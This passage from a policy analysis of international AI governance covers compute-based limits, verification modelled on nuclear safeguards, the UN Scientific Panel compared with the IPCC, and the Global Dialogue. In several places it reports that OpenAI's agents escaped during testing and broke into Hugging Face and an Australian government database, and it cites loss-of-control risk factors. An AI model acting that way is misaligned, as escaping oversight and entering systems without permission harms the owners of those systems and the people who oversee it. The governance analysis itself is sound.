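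But small data centres may catch up more slowly than the table suggests. Anson Ho points to evidence that some improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute used in the largest runs has also grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, they would use 125 times as much after three years. New dangers will probably appear first in those runs, at sites that inspectors can find. So a compute limit could give governments early warning of a new capability, even if it couldn't stop that capability from spreading later.

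In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist proposes comparing models by a different measure, their loss, which is a score for how badly they predict text they have not seen (Pachocki, 2026). A limit on loss would automatically account for more efficient training. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer notes that loss does not reflect the later stage of training, in which models learn to write code and solve science problems (Kaplan, 2026).

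This later training makes a large difference. Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, found that publicly downloadable models improved over time even at the same loss, about half as fast as the best such models. A limit on loss would therefore also allow more capable models over time, though the change would probably be slower than under a limit on compute. Inspectors would also need every company to measure loss on the same text, which none of them had used in training.

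### Where AI differs from nuclear material

Stolen plutonium leaves a shortfall that inspectors can look for, but if someone copies a model's weights, the original stays in place and nothing is missing. Once a developer has published the weights, there is no stock to count. Checks would therefore have to start before or during training, and developers would have to protect finished models from theft. Compute still matters after training, because running a model for millions of users takes many chips.

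Private companies develop most frontier AI, but this need not be a major obstacle to inspection, since private companies own many nuclear plants too. A nuclear safeguards agreement binds the government, which then has to make its companies admit inspectors. An AI treaty could work the same way, using national rules like those Belfield proposes.

Trade secrets are a bigger problem. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026 by the independent evaluator METR, examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic gave METR access to internal evidence but kept the right to remove non-public information from the report. According to the report, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because that evidence might help competitors.

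METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had made cuts. This precedent is encouraging because it shows that outsiders can examine a company's secrets without publishing them. An international agency would find it harder to win the same trust. The IAEA's safeguards staff come from nearly 100 countries, but the US government might not want Chinese inspectors inside Anthropic, and China might not want American inspectors inside its developers. Confidential computing could help with some tests, and so could jointly guarded data centres if anyone built them.

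Dangerous and ordinary uses are also harder to tell apart in AI than in nuclear technology. Inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, but *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that an AI data centre contains no physical traces that distinguish permitted from prohibited computing. The same model might help one person design a vaccine and another design a pathogen.

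Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, thinks a comprehensive ban would be practically impossible to verify. Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026) reports his reasons: AI developers are secretive, AI has many users, and the technology spreads quickly and often has both civilian and military uses. These are strong objections to any treaty that tries to police how people use AI, but weaker ones to a limit on the largest training runs, which only a few developers can carry out.

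Martin and Kelly argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026) that governments can constrain how companies develop and release frontier models in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. For instance, an inspector could check that a developer had reported a training run, carried out the required tests and protected the weights. The inspector wouldn't need to prove what every user intends, but these checks wouldn't prove that the model is safe, because tests can miss dangerous abilities.

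Inspections tied to public release would come too late for some risks. OpenAI's agents were still in testing when they escaped in July 2026, and a company might never release its most capable model. Under nuclear safeguards, governments have to report a new plant when they decide to build it. An AI treaty could likewise require notice before a large training run and independent tests before a company starts using the model internally.

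*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by US, Chinese and other researchers, argues that verification could make more cooperation possible by giving each country more confidence that the other is keeping its commitments. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda (2026) draws on nuclear arms control to advise negotiators not to plan around the worst case. The IAEA, for example, tries to detect the loss of quantities large enough to matter, rather than every missing gram. Panda also recommends settling definitions carefully and starting technical work before an agreement looks likely.

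Independent model evaluation could start soonest because evaluators already do it, but they currently need the developer's permission. An international agency would need a legal right to examine unreleased models, and the governments overseeing the agency would have to agree on how much of the results they could see.

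## Can a scientific panel on the IPCC model serve every state?

Before governments can agree on inspections or limits, they need to know what AI can do. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models, according to the first report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026). The 40 members of this panel, known as the UN Scientific Panel, summarise AI research for every UN member state. The UN took the idea from the IPCC but left out the feature that gives governments most control, line-by-line approval of the main conclusions, so no government can change what the UN panel writes.

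### How the IPCC writes a report

The IPCC has 195 member governments. Their delegates meet in plenary sessions and decide by consensus which reports to commission and what each will cover. They also elect a Bureau of 34 scientists to oversee the work. The IPCC assesses published research and does none of its own. Its authors work in three working groups, which cover the physical science of climate change, its effects and ways to limit it.

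Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, but the Bureau of each working group makes the final choice and can add experts known for their publications, as the IPCC (2021) explains. The authors do this work unpaid, on top of their usual jobs, according to the European Geosciences Union (EGU).

Each report goes through two main rounds of review. Any interested expert can comment on the first draft, and experts and governments comment on the second. According to the IPCC (2024), review editors check that the authors have properly considered every substantive comment. Governments then comment once more on the Summary for Policymakers. It is about 40 pages long, and far more officials read it than read the full report.

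The IPCC's sixth assessment, the latest it has completed, took almost seven and a half years, from the election of a new Bureau in October 2015 to the final synthesis in March 2023. *AR6 Quantification*, by the German research library TIB, counts seven reports, about 1,100 authors and roughly 10,000 pages. According to Climate Service Center Germany's *IPCC AR6 made easy*, the volume on physical science alone had 234 authors from 66 countries and received 78,007 review comments, which works out to about 333 per author.

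This volume took around three years from the authors' first meeting in 2018 to its approval in August 2021. An AI assessment published in July 2026 on the same timetable would have started in mid-2023, before most of today's leading models existed. Many authors surveyed for the *IPCC WGI AR6 Authors Survey Report* (2023) wanted the next update sooner to make it more useful to policymakers. But the number of review comments had more than tripled since the fourth assessment, and the number of climate papers had grown even faster.

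### What government approval does to the text

Governments accept the long chapters of an IPCC report as a whole, without editing them. They approve the summary line by line, as the IPCC's *Preparing Reports* sets out. Delegates propose changes to a sentence, and the authors judge whether each change fits the chapters. The authors can veto wording they consider inaccurate, according to Live Science's *How are IPCC reports written?*. But every line needs consensus, so they cannot make governments keep an accurate sentence.

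An author writing in ECO Magazine about one session called the process "gruelling for all concerned". Organisers schedule five days and reserve a sixth, which delegates often need.

Katharine Mach and colleagues measured the effect in a 2016 study in *Science Advances* by comparing drafts with approved summaries. Government review and approval usually made a summary longer, by 17 to 53 per cent across recent assessments, but summaries shrank when a subject was politically sensitive and governments could not agree. The researchers followed one summary through every stage of revision and found that its authors had made most of the changes before the final session opened. Less is therefore rewritten in the session than its reputation suggests, but governments can still remove a great deal there on the subjects they care about most.

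That happened in Berlin in 2014. Robert Stavins, an economist who had helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, complained that governments had cut almost three quarters of the summary's text on that subject. Delegates also removed charts that grouped countries' emissions by income, which could have affected negotiations over who should make the largest cuts. The evidence stayed in the full report, where fewer people would see it. *Governmental Approval*, a scholarly chapter whose author observed IPCC plenaries between 2014 and 2022, describes how approval becomes multilateral diplomacy when a statement touches on relations between states or on the UN climate talks.

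In exchange, the findings gain authority. The IPCC (2021) describes endorsement as governments' acknowledgement that a report is a definitive assessment. A government that has approved a sentence will also find it awkward to dispute it later. But approval does not guarantee that governments will welcome a report. In October 2018 governments approved the summary of a report on 1.5°C of warming. Two months later, at the yearly climate conference, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let the conference "welcome" the report.

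The need for consensus can also delay work before it starts. *Inside the IPCC 61st Plenary Meeting* (Merner and Dahl, 2024) describes days of intense debate in Sofia, where one of the main tasks was to agree when the next three working group reports would come out. Governments put off the decision, and they again failed to agree in Lima in October 2025. Part of the dispute was about whether the reports should be ready for a 2028 review of countries' climate efforts, so a government could influence climate talks by delaying the reports.

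### How the UN Scientific Panel differs

The panel's mandate comes from the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), usually known as resolution 79/325, which the Assembly adopted without a vote in August 2025. The panel must produce one summary report a year, which should be relevant to policy without recommending particular policies. It can add shorter briefs on particular subjects when it thinks them necessary. It assesses existing research, as the IPCC does, but unlike the IPCC it may not cover military uses.

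Anyone could apply to join the panel. More than 2,600 people applied, and three UN bodies reviewed the candidates, Inquirer Plus reported. The Secretary-General then recommended a list of 40, taking into account expertise, region and gender, and the General Assembly voted on the list as a whole. Governments could nominate people, but the Secretary-General only had to give those nominations "due consideration". No more than two members can share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff cannot serve.

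The panel's 40 members, eight of them African, come from 37 countries, with two each from China, Germany and the United States. That leaves 156 UN member states without a national on it, although panel members promise not to take instructions from any government. The panel elects one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. They are Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines.

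Candidates must disclose all financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest, and members must keep their disclosures up to date. But the resolution does not specify which conflicts would disqualify someone. That gap caused trouble when the Assembly voted on the list on 12 February 2026. Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because of Russia's nominee, alleging that the expert had close links to Russian state institutions and helped run a state-owned bank, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*.

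The list passed by 117 votes to two, with two abstentions. The United States and Paraguay voted against it, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 members did not vote. The United States called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. US allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026).

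Members serve three-year terms, until February 2029, but the Assembly can decide whether to continue the panel's terms of reference when it reviews the Global Digital Compact in its 2027–28 session. Governments can also question the co-chairs in the Assembly up to twice a year, so they have influence before the panel writes and after it publishes, but not over the text.

The UN also left out the IPCC's plenary of governments, large author teams and compulsory review rounds. Its panel may consult outside experts informally, but the resolution does not require the panel to share drafts or reply to comments.

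Leaving out government approval was probably right for AI. Under the IPCC's rule, the United States or China could have blocked any sentence in a summary. The panel's first report includes an estimate that the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China 15 per cent. Such figures compare named countries and resemble the charts that governments removed in Berlin.

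Dropping the review rounds is harder to defend, because reviewers can catch errors and omissions without having a veto. A four-week public comment period would fit into a yearly cycle.

### What the panel published in 2026

The panel first met in March and launched its preliminary report on 1 July, in time for the first Global Dialogue. Its members held a three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. They left wider consultation with outside experts for later. The report represents "broad consensus", so no member had to agree with every point.

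The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* mainly warns that safeguards cannot keep pace with what AI systems can do, according to the panel's web page. The report also covers uses in science and health, jobs, security, the environment, human rights, children and culture. A health ministry can act on one of its most useful findings without knowing how a language model works. In tests, machine translation into Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides".

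The panel also said it had found too little evidence to draw firm conclusions about AI's effect on employment or the whole economy, or about how much AI helps people outside governments to make biological weapons. It counted more than 40 types of AI governance instrument, from laws to companies' voluntary commitments, but found little evidence of how well they work.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief on 21 September, about two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In the press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio said that researchers had long feared a combination of three conditions: an AI system with a goal its makers did not intend, the ability to pursue it, and surroundings that allow it to. All three had now occurred together outside a laboratory. The panel concluded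 that stopping this incident did not show that people could reliably control more capable agents, but it did not predict a severe loss of control.

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, objected that the panel had treated the incident mainly as a technical failure of the model, when the company's poor oversight was to blame. They also questioned the choice of incident and criticised the panel's lack of transparency. Part of this seems unfair, since the panel named overlooked cybersecurity practices as the immediate lesson. But it called the problem with training methods the more serious concern. That emphasis matters because a government that sees a training problem will fund technical research, while one that sees negligence may tighten liability law. Officials without technical advisers could easily miss that the panel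 had chosen which to emphasise.

The complaint about transparency is stronger. On the day of the vote in February, the United Kingdom urged members to agree how they would use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish those procedures. The July report gives the number of meetings and describes the members' independence but contains little about how they settled disputes. Publishing dissenting views alongside each report would help and would take almost no time.

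At the July launch, Guterres told governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). Their response has been mixed. Two days after the brief came out, the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on safety risks from advanced AI, according to the Center on International Cooperation. France called the meeting, and Bengio addressed it. The brief probably helped focus the discussion, but the US representative warned against any drift "toward global governance". China had asked in February for the panel to make capacity-building a core issue, but the first brief covered a different subject.

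### The International AI Safety Report

Like the panel, the *International AI Safety Report* assesses AI research for governments. The countries at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit commissioned it, and 96 experts contributed to the first edition, which came out in January 2025. A "Key Update" followed in October, and the second full edition in February 2026. For that edition, 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the European Union each nominated someone to an advisory panel, but the experts had full discretion over the content, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

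| Feature | IPCC, sixth assessment | UN Scientific Panel | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments involved | 195 members | All 193 UN members | 29 countries nominated advisers in 2026 |
| Experts | About 1,100 authors | 40 members | Over 100 contributors |
| Who chooses them | Working group Bureaus, mostly from nominations | Secretary-General proposes, General Assembly appoints | Governments nominate only the advisers |
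| Subject | Climate change, its effects and responses | Opportunities, risks and effects of civilian AI | Capabilities, risks and safety of general-purpose AI |
| Time taken | About seven and a half years; three for the physical science volume | Three months for the first report, then yearly | About a year between editions, with an update in between |
| Do governments approve the text? | Yes, the summary line by line | No | No |

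The Safety Report shows that an assessment can involve governments without giving them a veto and still come out roughly every year. It also has more than twice as many experts as the panel, for a narrower subject. The panel has a wider membership and covers more topics, including languages and access, that matter to countries outside the advisory group.

The Safety Report and the panel are less independent of each other than they look. Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the panel, and India's Balaraman Ravindran has worked on both. The panel also cites the Safety Report for one of its main points, that governments may have to act before the evidence is complete. When both reports reach the same conclusion, that does not count as two separate confirmations. Sharing the work would still make sense, because the Safety Report's larger team could assess the technical research and leave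 the panel more time for questions from particular regions.

### What states without their own experts can get

A small foreign ministry cannot keep up with AI research, but the panel gives it a free summary that no company or rival government wrote. Guterres told the Security Council in November that the panel gives every country "the same evidence to work from", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). A small country can use that evidence to question a supplier's claims or support its position in negotiations with a larger country.

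The panel cannot replace national expertise, though. Its mandate is to analyse existing research, and the resolution gives it no right to test models or demand documents from developers. Much of the information about unreleased models comes from the companies that built them. If a company withholds a result, the panel and the governments that rely on it may never learn of it. An inspectorate with legal access could obtain such results, which is one reason to see a scientific panel and an agency like the IAEA as complements.

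General findings also need local interpretation. A health ministry can learn from the Tigrinya example about the risk in one language, but many countries have dozens. The panel cannot test translation software in each of them, so the ministry needs someone who knows how to commission such a test. Reading the report may also be difficult, since the panel's website offered the executive summary in all six official UN languages but the full report only in English and French.

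A lack of money also limits the panel. The resolution told the Secretary-General to support it from existing resources and invited voluntary contributions. The first report thanks Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private foundation's fund, without whom the panel could not have done its work. If donors want the panel to serve countries with no experts, they could pay for full translations and for staff to brief officials in regional groups. Both would be cheap compared with building a national AI safety institute in every country.

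### Why the same evidence can lead to different rules

Governments can accept every finding in a report and still want different things. One estimate puts the United States' share of the largest AI systems' computing power at three quarters. An American official may see that as a lead worth protecting, while a Bangladeshi official may see it as a reason to demand technology transfer. The panel could make the estimate more precise, but that would not settle who ought to own the chips.

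Governments can also agree that the evidence is incomplete but disagree about what to do in the meantime. A government that fears a catastrophe will want limits before anyone can prove they are needed, while one that expects large economic gains will ask for proof first. The choice between these positions depends on how much risk each country will accept and who would be harmed by a mistake.

A UN committee vote on 25 November shows how little a common report may change. By then governments had had the panel's findings for almost five months. The committee approved a Russian draft resolution on the UN's role in AI discussions, which also dealt with support for the panel, by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Objections from the European Union, Canada and Zambia did not concern the science. The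 EU thought the text tried to influence another UN process too early, Canada's objections were mainly procedural, and Zambia abstained because funding for poorer countries to take part in the next dialogue was not secured.

The IPCC's first assessment, in 1990, helped governments agree on the UN climate convention two years later. Yet the yearly climate conference did not call for a move away from fossil fuels until 2023, although the IPCC had reported for decades that burning them was the main cause of warming. Governments all had the same evidence, but oil exporters and low-lying islands had very different amounts to lose.

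Governments can also agree before the evidence is complete. They adopted the Montreal Protocol while scientists were still working out what had caused the ozone hole over Antarctica. Few companies made the chemicals it restricted, and substitutes seemed feasible. Few companies make frontier AI either, but they have no substitute to sell if governments limit it.

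## What do the Global Digital Compact and its dialogue let states do?

The UN Scientific Panel presents its findings each year at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments with different interests can respond to one another using the same evidence. The Dialogue cannot adopt rules. Its mandate comes from the non-binding Global Digital Compact and from the General Assembly resolution that carried out the Compact's main promises on AI.

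### What governments promised in 2024

UN members adopted the Compact on 22 September 2024 as an annex to the Pact for the Future, a declaration on reforming international cooperation. Most of the Compact concerns other digital matters, such as internet access, online safety and data, but the last of its five objectives is to improve the international governance of AI. Governments committed to creating a scientific panel and a dialogue within the UN, and called on standards bodies to make their AI standards compatible. They also asked the Secretary-General to suggest voluntary ways to fund AI capacity in developing countries.

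The Global Digital Compact's commitments are political promises that no parliament had to ratify, and a government that ignores them risks little more than criticism. Governments still created the promised panel and dialogue within two years, probably because neither took any power away from them.

The need for consensus weakened the text. According to *Unpacking Global Digital Compact*, by Germany's Friedrich Naumann Foundation, successive drafts became vaguer, and negotiators reduced the role of the UN human rights office. Shortly before the summit, the organisers used a silence procedure, under which a text counts as agreed unless someone objects by a deadline. More than ten states objected, according to the foundation's *Global Digital Compact adopted by UN Member States*.

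On the day of adoption, Russia proposed an amendment to the Pact, with Belarus and North Korea among its co-sponsors. It would have added that the UN must not intervene in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction. African states moved to set the amendment aside and won by 143 votes to seven, with 15 abstentions. The Assembly then adopted the Pact without a vote, and Russia distanced itself from the consensus.

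Argentina also dissociated itself from the Pact. Two days later, its president, Javier Milei, told the Assembly that the UN was imposing an ideological agenda on its members, and invited other countries to join Argentina's dissent. Both governments objected to the Pact as a whole, and AI was not their main complaint.

A state that dissociates itself puts on record that it does not consider itself committed, but it keeps its seat and its vote. Russia, for example, later voted to appoint the UN Scientific Panel and sponsored the November 2026 draft resolution on AI.

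### What resolution 79/325 allows

Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiations on how the panel and the dialogue would work, according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, an analysis by CSIS, a research institute in Washington. The General Assembly adopted the resulting resolution, 79/325, by consensus on 26 August 2025, and the UN launched the dialogue in New York a month later.

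The resolution gives the Dialogue seven subjects, which Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance officially launched* lists:

- safe and trustworthy AI
- gaps in capacity and access
- AI's social, ethical and technical implications
- the compatibility of different countries' rules
- human rights
- transparency and accountability
- open-source AI

The list covers most of what a government might want to raise about civilian AI. But a meeting can last at most two days and has to take place alongside another UN conference.

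Military AI is outside the Dialogue's mandate. CSIS reads this as a sign that states prefer to discuss it in separate security forums. The boundary is awkward because soldiers and civilians can use the same model. The mandate covers a company's AI agent breaking into a health ministry's database, but not a similar attack by a foreign army. The limit restricts the agenda more than the speeches. Brookings reports that Guterres repeated a call for controls on autonomous weapons at the opening of the Geneva meeting.

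The resolution also limits what a meeting can produce. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) describes the Dialogue as a "non-negotiating format", in which participants exchange experience and review evidence without drafting a treaty. Two ambassadors co-chair the meeting and write a summary afterwards. Unlike with an IPCC summary, no government can block a sentence in it, but the summary doesn't commit any government either.

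The co-chairs have a harder task in the second year, when they must hold consultations among governments to agree on "common understandings" about the priorities for international AI governance. These will feed into a review of the whole Compact and will be the first text from the Dialogue that governments have to agree on.

### Who came to Geneva

The first Dialogue took place on 6 and 7 July 2026. Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, co-chaired it. The Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* describes the choice of two smaller countries as an effort to move influence away from the Western states that usually dominate such forums.

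The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* counts delegations from 163 countries, so at least 30 of the 193 UN members sent nobody, although Brookings described all of them as taking part. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports that more than 1,000 organisations sent representatives and that more than 3,000 people took part, including over 60 ministers, so most delegations came without a minister. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives higher figures of over 4,200 participants and more than 170 countries, which would still leave about 20 members absent.

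The United States took part at working level. Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, spoke about AI adoption and economic growth. The G20 Interfaith Forum's *The First UN Global AI Dialogue Day 2, Part 2* reports that Strickland wanted industry to help shape standards because companies often understand AI development better than governments do. A senior European Commission official delivered the EU's statement, which warned against a race to the bottom.

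The organisers had consulted for six months and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Brookings reports that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. A government without computing power or trained staff can do little about the safety of a frontier model, but it can ask for help getting them, so its ranking doesn't mean that it regards AI as safe.

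The programme had four themes: the opportunities and implications of AI; the gaps between countries; safe, secure and trustworthy AI; and human rights and human oversight. A final session, "Dialogue of Dialogues", covered how the Dialogue should relate to other AI forums.

### What the co-chairs found

López and Tammsaar released their 18-page summary on 8 September. It identifies four areas of emerging agreement, which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out:

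- AI could do a great deal for development, if countries weigh its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions affect which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI, so investment and cooperation are essential.
- Everyone who develops or uses AI must take human rights into account throughout its life, and protect children in particular.
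- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is well placed to bring them together.

Almost any government could accept these points, because none specifies who must do what. The second comes closest to a request that would cost money to meet, but it doesn't specify how much or who would pay.

States may agree less about human rights than they appear to. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post on the *European Journal of International Law*'s blog, EJIL: Talk!, compared what delegations said in Geneva. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI grounded in international human rights law. The joint statement of the G77 and China did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom, and neither Türkiye's nor Japan's statement mentioned human rights. Leaving a subject out of a short speech is weak evidence of opposing it, especially in Japan's case. But a bloc of more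 than 130 countries negotiates its statements carefully, so its omission probably reflects a difference in priorities.

EJIL: Talk! found much more common ground on access to AI, and described it as the area where the Dialogue could produce commitments. It found little in the statements about which forum should stop AI from becoming a threat to peace or security.

The co-chairs acknowledged that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", as quoted in the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). These are most of the questions that founders of a new body would have to settle. States did not decide in Geneva whether the world needs an AI agency, what powers it would have or who would pay for it. Some delegations wanted to move faster. Costa Rica proposed that countries agree on a minimum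 level of compatibility between their rules before the 2027 meeting, according to the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*, an automatic transcript.

### A fund still looking for money

Access is also where states most need money, which the Dialogue cannot supply. Alison Gillwald of the think tank Research ICT Africa told TechCentral that during the negotiations on the Compact, South Africa and other countries held out for a solidarity fund for AI development. In the final text, states asked only for voluntary financing options.

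At the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Guterres called for a Global Fund for AI with a target of 3 billion dollars, to pay for skills, data and affordable computing power. He announced the fund in Geneva that July. It isn't clear how much governments or companies have paid in, if anything. In late November, the Barbados summit was still appealing for investment in AI capacity.

Even at its full target of 3 billion dollars, the fund would be small. Camelli and de Mooij cite a count by the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's agency for digital technology, in which more than 150 countries had no computing hub for AI. Divided equally among 150 countries, the fund would give each 20 million dollars. At about 30,000 dollars a chip, that would buy fewer than 700 H100s, before paying for a building, electricity or staff. A country could use them to run existing open models for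 its hospitals, or to adapt one to a local language. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of such chips. Regional centres would make better use of the money than 150 national ones, but governments would have to agree where to put them.

The Dialogue received no new money from the UN's regular budget, so it relies on voluntary contributions and on staff borrowed from existing UN bodies. Delegates from poor countries often need help paying the fare, which is why Zambia abstained in November.

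### What a state can get from the process

The Dialogue is most useful to governments that are rarely heard elsewhere. A small country can put its position on record in a national statement, which the UN publishes on its website. The country can also meet officials and companies that would not normally visit its capital, and hear the scientific panel present its report.

A state can also use the Dialogue to compare its laws with other countries' and look for ways to make them work together. Suppose two countries both require tests before a hospital uses an AI system, but ask for different documents. Their regulators might discover in Geneva that one test report could satisfy both. The Dialogue can't make either country accept the other's report, so the countries would have to change their own rules or sign a separate agreement.

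| What a state might want | Can the Dialogue provide it? | What else it would take |
|---|---|---|
| To state its position publicly | Yes | Nothing |
| To hear independent scientists on AI's risks | Yes, when the panel presents its yearly report | Staff at home who can apply the findings |
| To make its rules compatible with others' | It can start the discussion | Changes to national law, or an agreement between the countries |
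| To influence global priorities | Yes, through the "common understandings" planned for 2027 | Agreement among governments |
| Chips, training or money | No | Contributions to the Global Fund, or help from another country |
| Binding limits on frontier AI | No | A treaty, or laws in the countries where developers work |
| Inspections of a developer | No | A treaty or national law that gives inspectors access |
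| Penalties for breaking a rule | No | National penalties, trade measures or Security Council sanctions |

A country in Australia's position, where a foreign company's AI agent had entered a government database, could describe the incident to the Dialogue and ask other states to support a duty to report such cases. But it would have to wait for the next yearly meeting, and the company would not have to respond. It would do better to take an urgent complaint to the US government.

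### How much is the Dialogue worth?

Research institutes disagree about this, partly because they wrote at different times. CSIS, writing soon after the launch in September 2025, judged the Dialogue more important as a signal of political will than for any immediate effect on regulation. The United States, which leads in the technology, had rejected global governance of AI the day before, which made the forum much less relevant in the near term. CSIS also called the resolution's text a "minimum common denominator", but counted the broad participation of developing countries as an achievement.

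The Geneva meeting mostly confirmed this. It produced no rules, but a large majority of states attended. The United States, which had stayed away from the launch, sent an official. The official's working-level speech was a small step, but it suggests that Washington would rather be heard in the forum than ignore it.

The Brookings assessment came from a private discussion among experts two weeks after Geneva. Several were cautiously optimistic. They thought the panel's report had widened the UN's agenda from capacity-building to include safety, and more than one saw the Geneva meeting as the first real opportunity for governments in the global South to shape AI governance. Others found the discussion abstract. One speaker compared the UN's most plausible role to that of an orchestra's conductor, coordinating existing institutions without creating new frameworks. The comparison may overstate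 the UN's authority, since those institutions haven't necessarily agreed to follow it.

The Center on International Cooperation, at New York University, has been the most ambitious of the three. Before Geneva, Camelli and de Mooij wanted the first two sessions to lead to a Global AI Governance Roadmap, a single framework with six annexes for governments to negotiate. The first annex would set common tests for frontier models, shared risk categories and thresholds at which developers would have to disclose information. The other five would cover AI and information integrity, access to computing power, governments' own use of AI, compatible regulation, and options for new institutions.

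This plan would give states far more than a summary, and using annexes is sensible because a dispute over one subject need not delay the rest. But governments do not negotiate in the Dialogue, so they would have to draft the annexes elsewhere, probably in the General Assembly. Common tests for frontier models would also need the cooperation of American developers. The first session produced none of the annexes, although under the plan it was not expected to finish them.

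After Geneva the center's aims were more modest. *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), by de Mooij, argues that including every country on formally equal terms gives the forum its legitimacy but is also its main weakness, because it is hard to agree on more than the minimum every country will accept. De Mooij thinks that whether broad participation leads to political agreement will depend on what happens in the months between sessions.

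That seems right, since two days are too short to settle much. If 163 delegations each spoke for five minutes, it would take more than 13 hours. Diplomats in New York have to do the serious bargaining beforehand.

### What comes next in New York

The second Dialogue will meet in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, alongside a UN forum on science and technology for development. On 16 October 2026 the President of the General Assembly appointed its co-chairs, Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis, a country of about 50,000 people, and Jihoon Cha of South Korea, a major producer of memory chips.

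Chatham House's *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) warned that holding the dialogue in Geneva and New York could create financial, travel and visa barriers for some participants. In New York, visas will probably be a bigger problem for researchers and campaigners than for diplomats, because the United States has a legal duty to admit government delegates to UN meetings.

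The "common understandings" will be the main test of the session. Child protection looks like one of the easier subjects to agree on, because it stood out in the Geneva summary and G7 leaders had adopted a declaration on it in June. Governments should also be able to agree that poorer countries need more AI capacity, though they may disagree once someone proposes a figure. Frontier AI will be harder. A text saying governments should share information about serious incidents would give Guterres's proposed framework something to build on without requiring anyone to accept inspections.

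Whatever governments agree will go to the high-level review of the Compact, which the Center on International Cooperation expects in September 2027. The review matters to the Dialogue because the Dialogue's current mandate covers only one more session. Governments will have to decide whether to extend it, and could give the Dialogue a stronger role or let it lapse. The United Nations' *Follow-up and review action 13* provides for the Secretary-General, by then Guterres's successor, to submit a progress report before the review.

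## Which states and companies object, and what do they say?

Some of the governments that will decide the Global Dialogue's future in 2027 do not want it to become a stronger body. The United States matters most, because most frontier developers are American and its government rejects any world authority over AI. Other governments object only to some of the tasks such a body might have, or to particular parts of the UN.

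The designers of a body might win over a government that distrusts the Security Council by offering a new voting rule, but that would not persuade a government that wants no world authority at all.

| Government | A world body with powers over AI | The UN as a place for talks | Rules on AI at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Rejects it | Takes part, but opposes any move towards governance | Accepts them, sector by sector |
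| Argentina | Rejects it | Wants the UN to stick to peace and security | Opposes regulating in advance |
| Nigeria | Unclear | No objection reported | Opposes policy driven by fear |
| India | Unclear | Supports multilateral cooperation | Wants each country to choose its own |
| Russia | Wants each state to set its own controls | Accepts it, outside the Security Council and by consensus | Accepts them |
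| China | Wants a global framework with broad consensus; powers unclear | Wants the UN as the main channel | Accepts them |

### Why does the United States object?

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council on 24 September 2025 that "we totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" over AI. The quotation comes from an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025). At the international AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Kratsios said, "We totally reject global governance of AI."

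Kratsios fears that a central authority would stifle innovation and could become a means of oppression. He told the Council that excessive regulation made it more likely that someone would use AI for "tyranny and conquest". This is a serious objection to the strongest proposals, because a network of institutes able to halt training runs would have great power over one of the world's most valuable industries. Most of the companies it could halt are American. The objection is much weaker against the UN Scientific Panel, which the United States voted against even though the panel cannot order anyone to do anything.

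In New Delhi Kratsios also argued that AI governance "must be local", because it should serve the needs of particular people. That is right for much of AI, and no world body needs to decide how a school in Lagos uses a chatbot. But Australia could not have used local rules on schools or hospitals to make OpenAI test its agents more carefully before one of them entered an Australian government database. American law could do that, but Australians would then depend on a legislature they do not elect.

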